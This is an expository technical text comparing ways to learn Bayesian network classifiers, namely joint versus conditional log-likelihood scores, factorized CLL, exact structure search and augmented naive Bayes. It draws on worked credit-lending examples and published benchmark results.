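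All of the improvement in CLL comes from cases like these, where S and B agree. Their contribution to the log-loss falls from 0.397 to 0.307, but the arrow changes none of their predictions. Where S and B disagree, the arrow changes every prediction, and the contribution rises from 0.378 to 0.409. CLL adds the two groups together, so the larger improvement in cases where no prediction changes outweighs the worse log-loss in the 38% of cases where every prediction does.

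The choice under LL depends here on the irrelevant entry U. Without U, A → A′ would gain only 0.722 bits, less than the 0.881 from B → B′, so LL would favor B → B′, which leaves accuracy at 80%. CLL would still favor A → A′, the worse classifier, because U cancels out of the class probabilities.

Bilmes's correction gives yet another ranking. It scores A → A′ at 1.722 − 2 = −0.278 and B → B′ at 0.881 − 1 = −0.119. Both scores are negative, so a learner that added only arrows with positive scores would keep naive Bayes, with its 80% accuracy, and reject the true structure, which has the best CLL. The correction accounts for the fact that a copy adds no new information, but not for the fact that naive Bayes has already counted the copy as new information.

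### Errors that cancel

Naive Bayes did well in Example 2 because it made the same mistake with both sources. Doubling every piece of evidence squares the odds, and squaring cannot move odds from one side of 1 to the other. In a related result, Rish, Hellerstein and Thathachar (2001) prove in *An Analysis of Data Characteristics that Affect Naive Bayes Performance* that naive Bayes makes the best possible decisions if the classes are equally likely and every attribute is a one-to-one function of the first. Equal class probabilities matter because the model counts the evidence many times but the classes' initial probabilities only once.

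Rish and colleagues also simulated what happens as such a copy becomes noisy. Naive Bayes was close to the best possible classifier both when each of two attributes determined the other and when they were independent given the class, but it did worst in between. The mutual information between the attributes given the class, which LL rewards, fell steadily as the noise increased, so it did not track the error of naive Bayes.

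Uneven counting causes the errors. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (Langley and Sage, 1994) gives the example of a class that depends on whether at least two of three attributes are present. Naive Bayes learns this rule perfectly, but once a copy of one attribute is added to the data, it misclassifies one of the eight possible cases, no matter how many records it has. The copied attribute now has as much weight as the other two together, so the two cases in which it differs from both of them are exact ties. These cases belong to different classes, so a learner that always breaks ties the same way gets one of them wrong.

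Uneven counting doesn't always change a decision, however. Domingos and Pazzani analyze a classifier that counts one attribute twice and another once, as in Example 2 after the lender adds A → A′. They find that it departs from the best decision only in two narrow ranges of probabilities. In Example 2, S is right 80% of the time, so B counted twice prevails only if B is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this is a mistake only if B is right less than 80% of the time. Example 2 uses 0.7 for B because it falls in that range. At 0.65, adding A → A′ would do no harm.

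Errors can also cancel across more than two sources. In *When is the Naive Bayes approximation not so naive?*, Stephens, Flores Huerta and Ruíz Linares (2017) joined small groups of dependent attributes into larger artificial problems, also with true probabilities, and added up naive Bayes's errors in the log odds. With four strongly dependent pairs, more than half of the total error cancelled between pairs, and this share grew with the number of pairs. Correcting one pair can therefore remove an error that was offsetting another.

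### Without the one-arrow limit

Both examples prove that a step can improve the score without improving the classifier, even with perfect probabilities and a perfect choice of step. Neither shows that likelihood fails when the learner may use the true structure and has plenty of data, because in each example the structure with both arrows has the highest LL, the highest CLL and the highest possible accuracy. Friedman and colleagues also stress that, given enough independent records, the network with the best MDL score comes arbitrarily close to the true distribution.

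A search can still pass through a worse classifier on its way to that structure. In Example 2, a search guided by LL adds A → A′ first and B → B′ second, so accuracy goes from 80% to 70% and back. Stopping after A → A′ would leave the worse classifier, but BIC would not stop there if the sample frequencies matched the true probabilities. The report A has four possible values, so A → A′ adds 18 free parameters, while B → B′ adds two. Because BIC penalizes the extra parameters, it ranks B → B′ first until there are 56 cases. It accepts both arrows from 24 cases on, and with fewer it generally stops at the harmless B → B′.

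In Example 1, the search's starting point also matters. A search that starts with no arrows would add X1 → X2 and then stop at 50% accuracy because, as in the parity problem, neither the class nor X3 helps predict X4 without the other.

Practical methods usually limit the number of parents each attribute can have instead of the total number of arrows. *Efficient Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Linear Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses TAN and K-dependence Bayes, which allows each attribute up to K parents besides the class. TAN would reach 80% in both examples. The three-attribute example shows that such a limit can still exclude the link that matters.

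### Single steps on real data

Domingos and Pazzani tested how merging two attributes into one affects the accuracy of naive Bayes. In one artificial problem with six attributes, the class was true if at least two of A1, A5 and A6 were true and at least two of A2, A3 and A4 were. Naive Bayes was 92.8% accurate. Merging A1 and A2, the most closely related pair, reduced this to 90.1%, while merging A5 and A6, the least closely related pair, raised it to 96.9%. Naive Bayes can only add up separate contributions from the attributes, and in this problem that restriction did more harm than the dependence between attributes.

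In another test, they merged the most dependent pair in each of ten real data sets. Accuracy rose on five and fell on five. Most changes were smaller than one percentage point; the exceptions were a gain from 86.8% to 90.3% on chess endgames and a loss from 81.0% to 79.5% on horse colic. They also tried every pair in four of the data sets. The strength of a pair's dependence explained 21% of the variation in test accuracy on voting records, but less than 2% on each of the other three.

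Merging many pairs at once gave better results. Stephens and colleagues combined pairs of attribute values whose dependence was statistically significant, and compared the resulting classifier with naive Bayes on 23 data sets. Its error was significantly lower on twelve and significantly higher on four. One of the largest drops was on the mushroom data, from 4.75% to 0.13%. Error rose from 13.3% to 16.7% on credit applications and from 15.0% to 17.6% on heart disease.

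Those losses could come from a broken cancellation, as in Example 2, or from unreliable probability tables. All four data sets with losses had fewer than 1,000 records, while nine of the twelve with gains had more than 2,000.

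## The case for choosing structure by conditional likelihood

If joint likelihood misleads because it rewards a good description of the attributes, the obvious remedy is to score a structure by CLL alone, which leaves that part out. Grossman and Domingos, in *Learning Bayesian Network Classifiers by Maximizing Conditional Likelihood*, argue that good class probabilities matter for more than accuracy. A lender may want to rank applicants by risk, or may not yet know how much a default costs compared with turning away a good customer. Accurate class probabilities let the lender make the best decision whatever those costs turn out to be.

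Roos, Wettig and colleagues (2005) give another reason in *On Discriminative Bayesian Network Classifiers and Logistic Regression*. With enough data, the tables that maximize CLL give the lowest class log-loss possible for the chosen structure, even if its independence assumptions are false. The tables that maximize LL are guaranteed to do this only if the assumptions are true.

### Why CLL has no simple maximum

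Take a two-valued class. Let U be the joint probability of a record's attributes and its actual class, and V the joint probability of the same attributes and the other class. The record adds log U to LL, and to CLL it adds

log [U / (U + V)] = log U − log (U + V)

Because of the term log (U + V), CLL does not decompose and counting does not give the best tables. Roos and colleagues point out one exception. If the class has parents but no children, its probability given the attributes is an entry in its own table, and counting gives the best value. Such a table is rarely practical, because with 20 two-valued parents it would have about a million rows.

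*Efficient Heuristics for Discriminative Structure Learning of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Pernkopf and Bilmes, 2010) derives the slope of the conditional log likelihood for each table entry when the class has children. For naive Bayes, every slope is zero when the model's predicted probabilities add up to the observed counts. Among young borrowers, for example, the predicted probabilities of default must add up to the number who defaulted.

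Naive Bayes with observed frequencies fails this test on the lender's 100 loans. It predicts 12.9 defaults among the 36 young borrowers, but 12 defaulted. The table compares its probabilities with those that maximize CLL for the same structure.

| Borrowers | Number | Defaults | P(default), tables from counts | P(default), tables fitted by CLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low income | 15 | 9 | 0.636 | 0.592 |
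| Young, high income | 21 | 3 | 0.158 | 0.149 |
| Old, low income | 15 | 5 | 0.333 | 0.341 |
| Old, high income | 49 | 3 | 0.051 | 0.059 |

Fitting the tables raises CLL from −39.65 to −39.55. Adding the arrow from age to income and filling in the tables by counting gave −39.54. The arrow therefore raises CLL by 0.11 if the lender fills in the tables by counting, but by only 0.01 if the lender fits them by CLL. Some of the loss in CLL that seems to come from a missing arrow can therefore come from the values in the tables.

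### Fitting the tables of a fixed structure

In 2002 Greiner and Zhou published ELR (extended logistic regression), an algorithm that maximizes CLL for a structure chosen in advance. It starts from the observed frequencies, uses the slope of CLL to choose a direction for changing all the tables at once, moves in that direction until CLL stops rising, and repeats. Continuing until CLL reaches its maximum can overfit, so Grossman and Domingos used cross-validation to decide when to stop, testing different stopping points on records held back from the fitting.

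A climb like this finds the best tables only if CLL has a single peak. To show when it does, Roos and colleagues first simplify the network without changing its class predictions, by keeping only the Markov blanket of the class and joining all the parents of the class to one another. They then take the logarithm of every table entry, which turns the product of probabilities into a sum of weights. The result has the form of logistic regression, with one input for each combination of values in a table.

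The weights in a logistic regression can take any value, but the probabilities in each row of a table must add up to 1. Roos and colleagues prove that this restriction rules out no class predictions if, in the simplified network, any two variables with a common child are joined by an arrow. Naive Bayes and TAN both meet this condition. For these structures, CLL is a concave function of the weights, so every peak is a global maximum and any reasonable hill-climbing method will reach one. Roos and colleagues recommend working with the weights because CLL can still have two peaks along a straight line through the original probabilities.

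The counterexample has arrows from the class C and from an attribute X1 to a second attribute X2, but none between C and X1. In the four data records, C always equals X1, and within each class X2 is 1 once and 2 once. With probability tables estimated from the counts, the model gives each class a probability of one half.

Changing the probabilities in the table rows where C and X1 differ can improve CLL, even though those rows never occur in the data. Suppose X2 = 1 has probability 1 in those rows and just below 1 in the others. If X2 is 2, C must then equal X1, so the model predicts the class with certainty. If X2 is 1, the class probability stays near one half. This halves the average log-loss. Swapping the roles of 1 and 2 works equally well, so CLL has several separate peaks. With other data the peaks differ in height, and hill climbing can stop at a lower one.

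These tables make X2 = 1 almost certain, although X2 is 1 in only half of the records. They do not improve accuracy either, because when X2 is 1, the model gives the true class a probability slightly below one half. It therefore misclassifies all of those cases and is right half the time overall, no better than guessing.

Some structures differ only in arrows that the simplification step cancels out of the class predictions, such as the arrow from age to income in the lender's chain. A structure search guided by class predictions can treat these structures as equivalent, whereas LL gives them different scores.

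Roos and colleagues fitted the tables of naive Bayes by CLL on 18 data sets, training on 80% of the records and averaging over 20 random splits. Fitting by CLL gave the lower log-loss on 11 data sets, but ordinary naive Bayes was more accurate on 11 and tied on two. When CLL fitting reduced accuracy, the loss was mostly small, but some of its gains were large. On a data set of tic-tac-toe positions, it raised accuracy from 69.7% to 98.1%.

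Overfitting probably explains some of the cases where conditional fitting does worse. Wettig, Grünwald and colleagues note in *When Discriminative Learning of Bayesian Network Parameters Is Easy* that joint likelihood sometimes does better on very small data sets, apparently because conditional fitting overfits more easily. They suggest simplifying the model in such cases instead of returning to joint likelihood. Roos and colleagues tried this by dropping weights that contributed little, and got similar results with only about one weight in six.

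### Choosing the structure by CLL and counting for the tables

Greiner and Zhou take the structure as given. Grossman and Domingos search for it with BNC, a hill-climbing algorithm that starts with no arrows and allows each variable at most two parents. At each step, BNC fills in the candidates' tables by counting, which avoids having to fit each one to maximize CLL, and moves to the candidate with the highest CLL on the training data.

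If the structure is correct, estimating the probability tables by counting gives the same result as fitting them by conditional log likelihood (CLL), given enough data. A variant of BNC that used an MDL penalty instead of limiting the number of parents did significantly worse than the version with the limit.

One-step search is still weak on parity-like problems, even with a different score. In Example 1, if the sample frequencies matched the true probabilities, no single arrow would raise CLL, so BNC would stop before adding any.

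To test the shortcut, Grossman and Domingos also ran a search that fitted every candidate's tables by CLL. On the smallest data sets, this took about 100 times as long as BNC, which needed several minutes. They then sped it up by fitting on only 200 random records during the search and limiting the number of steps. The faster version still took an hour or two on small data sets and about five hours on medium ones, and they stopped a run on one larger data set after two days. Neither version gave better results than BNC in the runs that finished. The experiment supports the shortcut for small and medium data sets but doesn't show whether full fitting would help on large ones.

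The main test used the same 25 data sets as Friedman and colleagues. BNC had better class probabilities than naive Bayes (p < 0.001) and, with weaker evidence, a lower error rate (p < 0.06). It also had better class probabilities than TAN (p < 0.06), but their error rates were about the same, and TAN was more accurate on 14 of the 25 data sets. BNC clearly beat, on both measures, an unrestricted network chosen by marginal likelihood with a greedy search.

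The most informative comparison is with a search that also allowed two parents per variable and estimated the probability tables by counting, but used LL as its score. The table gives results for the five data sets discussed earlier. Each cell shows the error in percent, followed by the class log-loss per test case.

| Data set | Naive Bayes | TAN | Two parents, scored by LL | Two parents, scored by CLL (BNC) |
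|---|---|---|---|---|
| soybean-large | 8.52 / 0.441 | 6.44 / 0.171 | 9.22 / 0.251 | 7.54 / 0.200 |
| satimage | 19.15 / 3.120 | 13.95 / 0.751 | 18.40 / 0.510 | 17.45 / 0.453 |
| waveform-21 | 21.42 / 0.876 | 25.34 / 0.779 | 25.43 / 0.630 | 26.70 / 0.714 |
| vehicle | 38.92 / 2.034 | 27.18 / 0.741 | 34.51 / 0.743 | 29.22 / 0.686 |
| chess | 12.66 / 0.298 | 7.60 / 0.190 | 9.66 / 0.263 | 4.22 / 0.135 |

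On soybean-large and satimage, where the networks of Friedman and colleagues did badly, even the search using log likelihood (LL) now came close to naive Bayes or beat it. Changing the score from LL to conditional log likelihood (CLL) improved results further on four of the five data sets, most of all on chess. Differences in log-loss still did not reliably match differences in error. On satimage, BNC cut the log-loss of naive Bayes by 85% but its error by less than two points, and on waveform-21 naive Bayes had the lowest error despite having the highest log-loss.

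Over all 25 data sets, choosing the structure by CLL gave a lower error than choosing it by LL on 16 and a higher one on 8, with one tie. This supports the argument for CLL, though not conclusively (p < 0.069). Surprisingly, the networks chosen by LL had the better test CLL on 15 of the 25. Overfitting may be the reason, because a structure chosen for its CLL on a few hundred records may not have a good CLL on new ones. On all five data sets with more than 1,000 training records, the networks chosen by CLL had both the lower error and the better test CLL.

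Grossman and Domingos also found that naive Bayes and TAN with tables fitted by ELR did about as well as BNC. Applying ELR to the networks BNC chose did not improve them further. Changing either the structure or the tables can correct much of the same error, as in the lender's example.

### Factorized CLL: a score that splits into separate terms

BNC still has to recompute the class probabilities of the training records for every candidate. Carvalho, Roos and colleagues (2011), in *Discriminative Learning of Bayesian Networks via Factorized Conditional Log-Likelihood*, replace CLL with an approximation that has one term per variable, like LL. They start from a two-valued class and look for the best formula of the form

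log [U / (U + V)] ≈ α log U + β log V + γ

Log U and log V split by variable, so the formula does too. To choose the three constants, Carvalho and colleagues assume that U and V are independent and equally likely to take any value between zero and some small maximum. Minimizing the average squared error gives α = 0.661 and β = −0.339, whatever the maximum is. The typical error is 0.35 bits per record, but the error grows without limit as U or V approaches zero.

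Rearranging the formula shows what the new score rewards:

α log U + β log V = 0.322 log U + 0.339 log (U / V)

The second part depends on the odds between the classes, as it should. The first part is LL with a smaller weight, and it comes entirely from the approximation. If U and V both halve, the true class probability stays the same, but the approximation falls by 0.322 bits. The approximation therefore still partly rewards a model for describing the attributes well.

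The odds create another difficulty. If an attribute value occurs in only one class, counting makes V zero for those records and log (U / V) infinite. Carvalho and colleagues therefore make a second approximation, which replaces the logarithm of the odds with a bounded term and changes its weight from 0.339 to 0.557. Observed frequencies then maximize the score, so the learner can again fill in the tables by counting. For an attribute X with parents Π besides the class, the part of the score that depends on the choice of parents is

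N × [0.322 × I(X; Π | C) + 0.557 × I(X; Π; C)]

The first term is the conditional mutual information that LL rewards. The second is the interaction information, which measures how much more X reveals about the class once Π is known:

I(X; Π; C) = I(X; C | Π) − I(X; C) = I(X; Π | C) − I(X; Π)

It is positive when the attributes are more informative in combination, as in the exclusive-or problems, and negative when they repeat each other. With a single parent, the last expression is the correction that Bilmes proposed. Factorized CLL therefore combines LL with that correction, putting about 37% of the weight on LL and 63% on the correction.

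The two worked examples show the effect of the compromise. All the values are in bits per case.

| Link | Conditional mutual information | Interaction information | Factorized CLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1–X2 in Example 1 (irrelevant) | 0.714 | 0 | 0.23 |
| X3–X4 in Example 1 (useful) | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.24 |
| A–A′ in Example 2 (harmful alone) | 1.722 | −0.278 | 0.40 |
| B–B′ in Example 2 (harmless alone) | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0.22 |

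In Example 1, factorized CLL chooses the useful link by a small margin. If X2 copied X1 with probability 0.97 instead of 0.95, the irrelevant link would score 0.26 and be chosen instead. In the three-attribute example of Narasimhan and Bilmes, the links score 0.074 for X2–X3, 0.061 for X1–X2 and 0.058 for X1–X3, so factorized CLL picks the tree with the highest error, as LL does.

In Example 2, a learner limited to one arrow would still pick the harmful one. Without the limit, it would add both, since both scores are positive, and arrive at the true structure. A learner that used only interaction information would reject both. This may partly explain why Carvalho and colleagues got poor results when they kept only the interaction term.

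Pernkopf and Bilmes (2005), in *Discriminative versus Generative Parameter and Structure Learning of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, had the same problem when they built trees from links with positive interaction information. Some trees had very few links. On satimage, where neighboring brightness readings largely repeat one another, the method added no links and stayed at the 81.75% accuracy of naive Bayes. The usual TAN tree, which uses conditional mutual information, reached 86.90%. Averaged over the 25 data sets, the two methods were almost equal, at 84.0% for interaction information and 84.2% for conditional mutual information.

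On the same 25 data sets, Carvalho and colleagues found that TAN was significantly more accurate when they chose the tree by factorized CLL instead of LL (p = 0.02). Accuracy improved similarly with a hill-climbing search that allowed up to two parents per variable (p = 0.01). The new classifiers were also more accurate than logistic regression and C4.5, and about as accurate as TAN fitted by ELR and support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates the classes. The new classifiers took 1 to 3 seconds to learn from all 25 data sets, while ELR took one to two hours.

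These gains do not show that a closer approximation to CLL gives a better classifier. Carvalho and colleagues also tested their first approximation, before the second change. It was closer to CLL than the more successful score that followed, but it did no better than LL, possibly because of its infinite values.

### Whether to correct the structure or the tables

Pernkopf and Bilmes (2010) constructed a case in which only the right structure can solve the problem. It closely resembles the three-attribute example, and the usual TAN algorithm again left out the useful link, X1–X3. Fitting the tables by CLL made no significant difference, but a tree with that link classified about as well as a support vector machine.

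To find such trees on real data, Pernkopf and Bilmes first order the attributes, starting with the one most informative about the class and then adding whichever is most informative given those already chosen. Each attribute may take a parent only from those before it, and only if that improves accuracy on the training data. This search was 10 to 40 times faster than one that considered every link at each step, with similar accuracy. In another test, they chose the parents by CLL instead. Their ordering gave a higher training CLL than random orders in 28 of 31 cases, though they caution that a higher CLL does not guarantee higher accuracy.

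They then combined different structures with different ways of filling in the tables. The table shows percentage accuracy on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and on classifying speech sounds from the TIMIT recordings into 39 types.

| Structure | Tables | MNIST | USPS | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | counts | 83.73 | 87.10 | 61.70 |
| Naive Bayes | fitted by CLL | 91.70 | 93.67 | 70.33 |
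| TAN, tree chosen by LL | counts | 91.28 | 91.90 | 65.40 |
| TAN, tree chosen by the ordered search | counts | 92.01 | 92.40 | 66.61 |
| TAN, tree chosen by LL | fitted by CLL | 93.80 | 94.87 | 66.31 |
| TAN, tree chosen by the ordered search | fitted by CLL | 93.39 | 94.90 | 66.87 |

With tables from counts, the better tree added 0.5 to 1.2 points, while fitting the tables of naive Bayes added 6.6 to 8.6. After CLL fitting, the choice between the two trees made little difference, and on MNIST the tree chosen by LL was slightly ahead. On the speech data, naive Bayes with fitted tables beat every tree. Pernkopf and Bilmes suggest this happened because processing the recordings had already removed much of the correlation between attributes, and because the trees with fitted tables overfitted.

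These results weaken the case for focusing only on structure. A simple structure may be enough if the learner can fit the tables by CLL. If it has to estimate them from counts, choosing the structure for how well it predicts the class brings a smaller but fairly consistent gain.

According to *Efficient Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Linear Smoothing*, recent Bayesian network classifiers usually learn their structure discriminatively but still estimate each entry in their probability tables separately. The paper improves these estimates without using conditional log-likelihood. It estimates the rows of a table together, so that the estimates for a row with few records also draw on rows with similar parent values. On 50 data sets with numerical attributes divided into ranges, the resulting classifiers were competitive with random forests, a leading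 method that combines many decision trees.

### Missing attributes

A model of the joint distribution can classify a case with missing attributes by summing the joint probabilities over all the values those attributes could take. For naive Bayes, this means leaving out the factors for the missing attributes.

Fitting the tables by CLL can spoil this. In Example 2, CLL fitting can correct the double counting of the report A and its copy A′ by giving each half the weight. If A′ is then missing from a new case, the classifier counts only half of the report's evidence. With tables from counts, naive Bayes would give A its full weight, which is exactly right.

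Pernkopf and Bilmes randomly removed attributes from the test cases in speech data with 20 attributes. Naive Bayes with fitted tables did well on complete cases. Once more than three attributes were missing, it was less accurate than a tree whose structure was chosen for training accuracy and whose tables came from counts. Such trees also remained more accurate than the usual TAN tree when attributes were missing. Models with discriminatively chosen structures could therefore still handle missing attributes, as long as their tables came from counts.

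## The case for keeping the joint likelihood and searching better

CLL doesn't split into one term per variable, so a learner that scores structures by CLL usually has to use an approximate search. The joint score does split, and Sugahara and Ueno argue for keeping it and using an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the best-scoring structure. They point out that the studies favoring CLL used searches that could miss that structure. With enough data, marginal likelihood leads to the true distribution, so on large data sets it should classify about as well as CLL. They attribute its failures on small data sets to structures that give the class many parents.

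### From the true distribution to the best decisions

A structure can represent the true distribution if every independence it assumes holds. The complete graph always can, because it assumes none, but it has the most parameters. Marginal likelihood is consistent, which means that with a large enough sample, every structure that can represent the true distribution scores higher than every structure that cannot, and among those that can, the ones with fewer parameters score higher. The probability tables of the highest-scoring structure approach the true probabilities as the data grow.

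It remains to show that a model close to the true distribution classifies well. Write P for the true distribution, Q for the model and x for all the attributes together. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is the average, over cases drawn from P, of

log [P(c, x) / Q(c, x)]

The KL divergence between P and the model's distribution is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The average of log P is the same for every model, so raising a model's expected log-likelihood per case lowers its KL divergence by the same amount.

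For a case with attributes x, let c\* be the class that is really most probable and ĉ the class that the model picks. The model's excess error, compared with the best possible classifier, is P(c\* | x) − P(ĉ | x). The model picked ĉ because Q(ĉ | x) is at least as large as Q(c\* | x). Adding the difference between these two therefore cannot make the expression smaller:

P(c\* | x) − P(ĉ | x) ≤ [P(c\* | x) − Q(c\* | x)] + [Q(ĉ | x) − P(ĉ | x)]

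The right-hand side is at most the sum over all classes of |P(c | x) − Q(c | x)|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this sum to the square root of twice the KL divergence between the two sets of class probabilities, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The next step is to average over x. An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so

excess error ≤ √(2 × conditional KL)

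where the conditional KL is the average divergence between the true class probabilities and the model's. The joint KL splits in the same way as LL:

joint KL = conditional KL + KL of the attributes alone

Neither part can be negative, which gives

excess error ≤ √(2 × conditional KL) ≤ √(2 × joint KL)

If the joint KL falls to zero, so does the excess error. But the bound is loose. To guarantee an excess error of at most one percentage point, the joint KL has to be below 0.00005 nats per case. It is also only an upper limit, so a model with a lower limit can still make more errors. This happens in Example 2, the lender's credit report and second opinion with their accidental copies:

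| Arrows added | Joint KL (nats) | Conditional KL (nats) | Limit on excess error from conditional KL | Actual excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.80 | 0.090 | 42 points | 0 |
| A → A′ | 0.61 | 0.049 | 31 points | 10 points |
| B → B′ | 1.19 | 0.107 | 46 points | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the three imperfect models, the one with A → A′ has the lowest divergence on both measures but is the only one that makes avoidable errors. The limits from the joint KL are above 100 points for all three, so they rule out nothing.

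The inequality supports CLL at least as well as LL, because the conditional KL gives the tighter bound. The advantage of LL is practical, because the tables can be filled in by counting and an exact search is possible.

### How an exact search works

Every graph without cycles has at least one variable with no children, a "sink". Suppose income is a sink in the lender's best network. No other variable's table involves income, so choosing its parents from age and default does not affect the rest of the score. The rest of the network must therefore be the best network for age and default alone.

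The lender does not know which variable is the sink, so the algorithm tries all three and keeps the one with the highest total. It first finds the best network for each single variable, then for each pair, and then for all three.

With n variables, the algorithm has to score n × 2^(n−1) combinations of a variable and a set of parents, or about 96 million for 23 variables. Sugahara and Ueno's program took 2.8 hours on waveform-21, which has 22 variables including the class. Sugahara, Kishida and colleagues write in *Recursive autonomy identification-based learning of augmented naive Bayes classifiers* that exact methods cannot handle more than 60 variables.

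### The comparison on 43 data sets

Sugahara and Ueno tested exact search on 43 public data sets with 5 to 23 variables and 24 to 30,488 records. They split numerical attributes at the median, removed records with missing values and lightly smoothed all the tables. They measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, testing on each tenth of the records in turn.

The table gives average accuracies in percent. Three of the methods are based on CLL. The first, BNC, is the greedy search of Grossman and Domingos, with at most two parents per variable. The second finds the TAN tree that maximizes an approximation of CLL similar to factorized CLL. The third, by Mihaljević and colleagues, is a greedy CLL search that groups structures with the same independence assumptions into a single candidate. The last two rows restrict the exact BDeu search to augmented naive Bayes.

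| Method | Under 200 records (9 sets) | 200 to 10,000 records (27 sets) | Over 10,000 records (7 sets) | All 43 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 79.0 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 77.64 |
| BDeu, greedy search | 77.9 | 78.3 | 81.3 | 78.67 |
| BDeu, exact search | 73.7 | 81.1 | 81.6 | 79.63 |
| CLL, BNC | 76.7 | 80.3 | 79.3 | 79.36 |
| Approximate CLL, TAN | 76.6 | 80.8 | 77.8 | 79.43 |
| CLL, Mihaljević and colleagues | 81.4 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 79.44 |
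| BDeu, exact augmented naive Bayes | 76.6 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 80.61 |
| The same, with irrelevant attributes removed | 81.2 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 81.84 |

The published results list some accuracies under the wrong data sets. For example, the accuracies listed for Nursery, which has 12,960 records, are all multiples of 1/87 and evidently belong to a data set of 87 records. The size groups in the table correct for this error, which doesn't affect the averages over all 43 sets.

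On the largest data sets, exact BDeu search beat all three CLL methods by at least two points. This surprised Sugahara and Ueno, who had expected the two scores to perform about equally. But greedy BDeu search did almost as well, so exact search added only 0.3 points.

Exact search helped most on the medium-sized sets. It raised accuracy from 67.5% to 83.4% on tic-tac-toe and from 84.5% to 100% on MONK's Problems. In both, the class depends on combinations of attributes, and a search that adds one arrow at a time can miss these. About a third of the average gain on medium-sized sets comes from one breast-cancer data set. Every other method scored at least 89% on it, so greedy BDeu's score of about 71% may be an error.

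Across all 43 data sets, exact BDeu search was more accurate than greedy BDeu search on 25, less accurate on 11 and tied on 7. This supports the claim that better search improves classification, although not on the smallest data sets.

### Whether the score or the search made the difference

The comparison with CLL is harder to interpret because the methods differ in their score, their search and the structures they allow. On a set of brain recordings, for example, exact BDeu reached 68.1% accuracy and BNC 63.7%. Sugahara and Ueno attribute poor results like BNC's to its limit on how many parents a variable can have. In their own networks for these data, some variables had five parents.

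In one fairer test of the score, two methods both used hill-climbing over unrestricted networks, one with BDeu and the other with CLL minus the usual MDL penalty. The CLL version was more accurate on 19 data sets, less accurate on 20 and tied on four. Its average accuracy was lower, at 77.21% against 78.67%, mainly because of a few very poor results, such as 33.3% on Balance Scale, where BDeu reached 91.5%. Neither score was consistently better with the same kind of search, though the two methods also penalized complexity differently.

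The comparison lacks an exact search by CLL, which Sugahara and Ueno consider computationally infeasible. Kontkanen, Silander and colleagues did score every candidate in their 1999 study, and marginal likelihood picked mediocre classifiers, but the candidates were only naive Bayes and its simplifications. None of these models can represent a true distribution that requires arrows between attributes, and in that case consistency does not guarantee that marginal likelihood will pick a good classifier.

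Madden's 2009 experiment gives a different reason to doubt that greedy search caused the early failures. Once every method used the same smoothing, unrestricted networks found by ordinary approximate searches were about as accurate as TAN.

### Too many parents and too few records

On the smallest data sets, exact BDeu search did worse than both greedy search and naive Bayes. One of Sugahara and Ueno's main examples is Hayes-Roth, which has four attributes and 132 records. In the best-scoring networks, the class had three parents and no children, so its probability table had a separate row for every combination of the parents' values. On average, 17 of these rows had no training records. Smoothing gives all classes the same probability in an empty row, which leaves no basis for choosing among them. These networks had an accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 81.8% for naive Bayes.

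The problem is even clearer in mux6, an artificial data set that contains each combination of six two-valued attributes exactly once. All six attributes help determine the class, and the exact search usually made all six parents of the class. That structure is correct, but it gives each record its own row in the class's table. When a record is in the test set, its row has no training data, so the classifier can only guess. Its accuracy was 45.3%.

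The largest loss, however, was on the hepatitis data set, which has 80 records. Exact search scored 58.8% and greedy search 85.0%. The class had only 1.3 parents on average and its table had almost no empty rows, so having many parents does not explain this loss. Hepatitis alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the gap between exact and greedy search on the nine smallest data sets.

Sugahara, Kishida and colleagues later repeated the exact search on 22 of the data sets, which did not include Hayes-Roth or mux6. This time it scored 92.5% on hepatitis and beat naive Bayes on all four sets with fewer than 200 records. The two papers describe nearly the same procedure, so the size of the change casts doubt on the hepatitis result and on any general rule about small samples.

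### Forbidding the class any parents

Sugahara and Ueno's solution is to search only augmented naive Bayes structures, which give the class no parents. This need not exclude the true distribution. Suppose default really depends on age and income, which are independent of each other. The lender's network is age → default ← income. The lender can reverse both arrows if it also adds one from age to income:

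P(age) × P(income) × P(default | age, income) = P(default) × P(age | default) × P(income | age, default)

The two sides describe the same distribution, but the network on the right has seven free parameters instead of six because it does not assume that age and income are independent.

With little data, the augmented network can leave out the arrow from age to income and fall back on naive Bayes, where each attribute has its own small table. If age and income are instead parents of default, the lender needs a row for every combination of their values to use both. On Hayes-Roth and mux6, exact augmented naive Bayes had the same accuracy as naive Bayes, 81.8% and 54.7%, so the repair apparently worked there by adding no arrows to naive Bayes.

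Sugahara and Ueno prove that, with enough data, the best-scoring augmented naive Bayes gives the same class probabilities as the true network. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Some Bayesian network has exactly the same independences as the true distribution.
2. Every attribute belongs to the Markov blanket of the class in that network.
3. An arrow directly links every attribute in the Markov blanket to the class.

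Heckerman's fraud example violates the third assumption, because age and sex matter only as parents of jewellery purchases. With enough data, the predictions can still be right, since an augmented network can represent the true distribution, but doing so requires estimating more parameters than necessary.

Simulations support this reading. On a five-variable network that satisfies the last two assumptions, the KL divergence between the learned and true class probabilities was zero with 1,000 or more records. On an eight-variable network that violates both, it was 0.076 with 1,000 records and 0.000036 with 100,000. By the bound above, the excess error with 100,000 records is less than one percentage point.

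On the 43 data sets, the restriction raised the average accuracy of exact BDeu search from 79.63% to 80.61%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). In the later test on 22 data sets, exact search averaged 83.66% without the restriction and 83.60% with it.

The restriction helped much more on 13 larger data sets, which had 37 to 1,301 variables and were too large for exact search. Sugahara, Kishida and colleagues built these networks with independence tests based on marginal likelihood. Average accuracy was 57.9% for unrestricted networks, 66.1% for naive Bayes, 70.4% for TAN and 73.7% for augmented naive Bayes. On one set with 256 attributes, the Markov blanket of the class in the unrestricted network contained only about four arrows, and the network's accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 87.9% for augmented naive Bayes.

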